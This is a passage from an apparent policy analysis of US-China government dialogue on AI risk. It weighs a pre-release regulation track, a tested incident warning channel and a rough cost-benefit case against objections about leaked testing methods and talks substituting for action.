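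Abiri argues in Caixin for a more ambitious step, in which the two governments would next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. The record offers some support, since talks have worked best where regulators at home already wanted a rule. Beijing regulates AI services before release, so it could take part easily. But the Trump administration has resisted new requirements, so at present such talks would probably end with each side describing its own regulatory system.

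None of these designs fully solves the problem of one side not answering. The two governments could at least test the channel with an unannounced message every month and publish how many each side answered within an hour. This would cost almost nothing and would show whether the channel works before anyone needs it. Neither government published such a count for the 2016 cybercrime hotline.

### Whether talks with low odds are worth holding

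The case for going ahead rests on the low cost. The State Department spent or committed $5.8 million on the first climate group's clean energy work through September 2015. If there were a 2 percent chance each year of an AI incident that cost the two countries $50 billion, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. If the warning channel had a one-in-five chance of working, and a working channel would reduce the expected loss by 5 percent, it would save $10 million a year on average. The dialogue would then be worth holding even though it would probably fail.

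The opponents' best reply is that the talks risk harms greater than the money spent on them. If an exchange of testing methods taught an attacker something that raised the expected loss by 1 percent, it would wipe out the whole $10 million. Talks can also become a substitute for action, as critics said of the human rights dialogue. An administration that does not want to regulate AI could point to the dialogue as proof that it is dealing with the risks. Washington might also make concessions to keep the talks going, such as delaying an export control it would otherwise have imposed. This worry has some basis, because China got credit twice for the same UN visits in the human rights dialogue.

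These objections apply more to some of the two governments' proposals than to others. A warning about an attack in progress reveals little that the victim would not soon learn, and a list of contacts seems unlikely to reduce the pressure for better laws. The case for the warning channel is therefore strong even if it is unlikely to succeed. Exchanging tests for the most dangerous abilities could do real harm, so it would need much better odds of success to be justified. The governments give up nothing by promising restraint, but relying on such a promise could be dangerous. If American commanders assumed that a human had approved every Chinese launch, they might read a software error as a deliberate attack.
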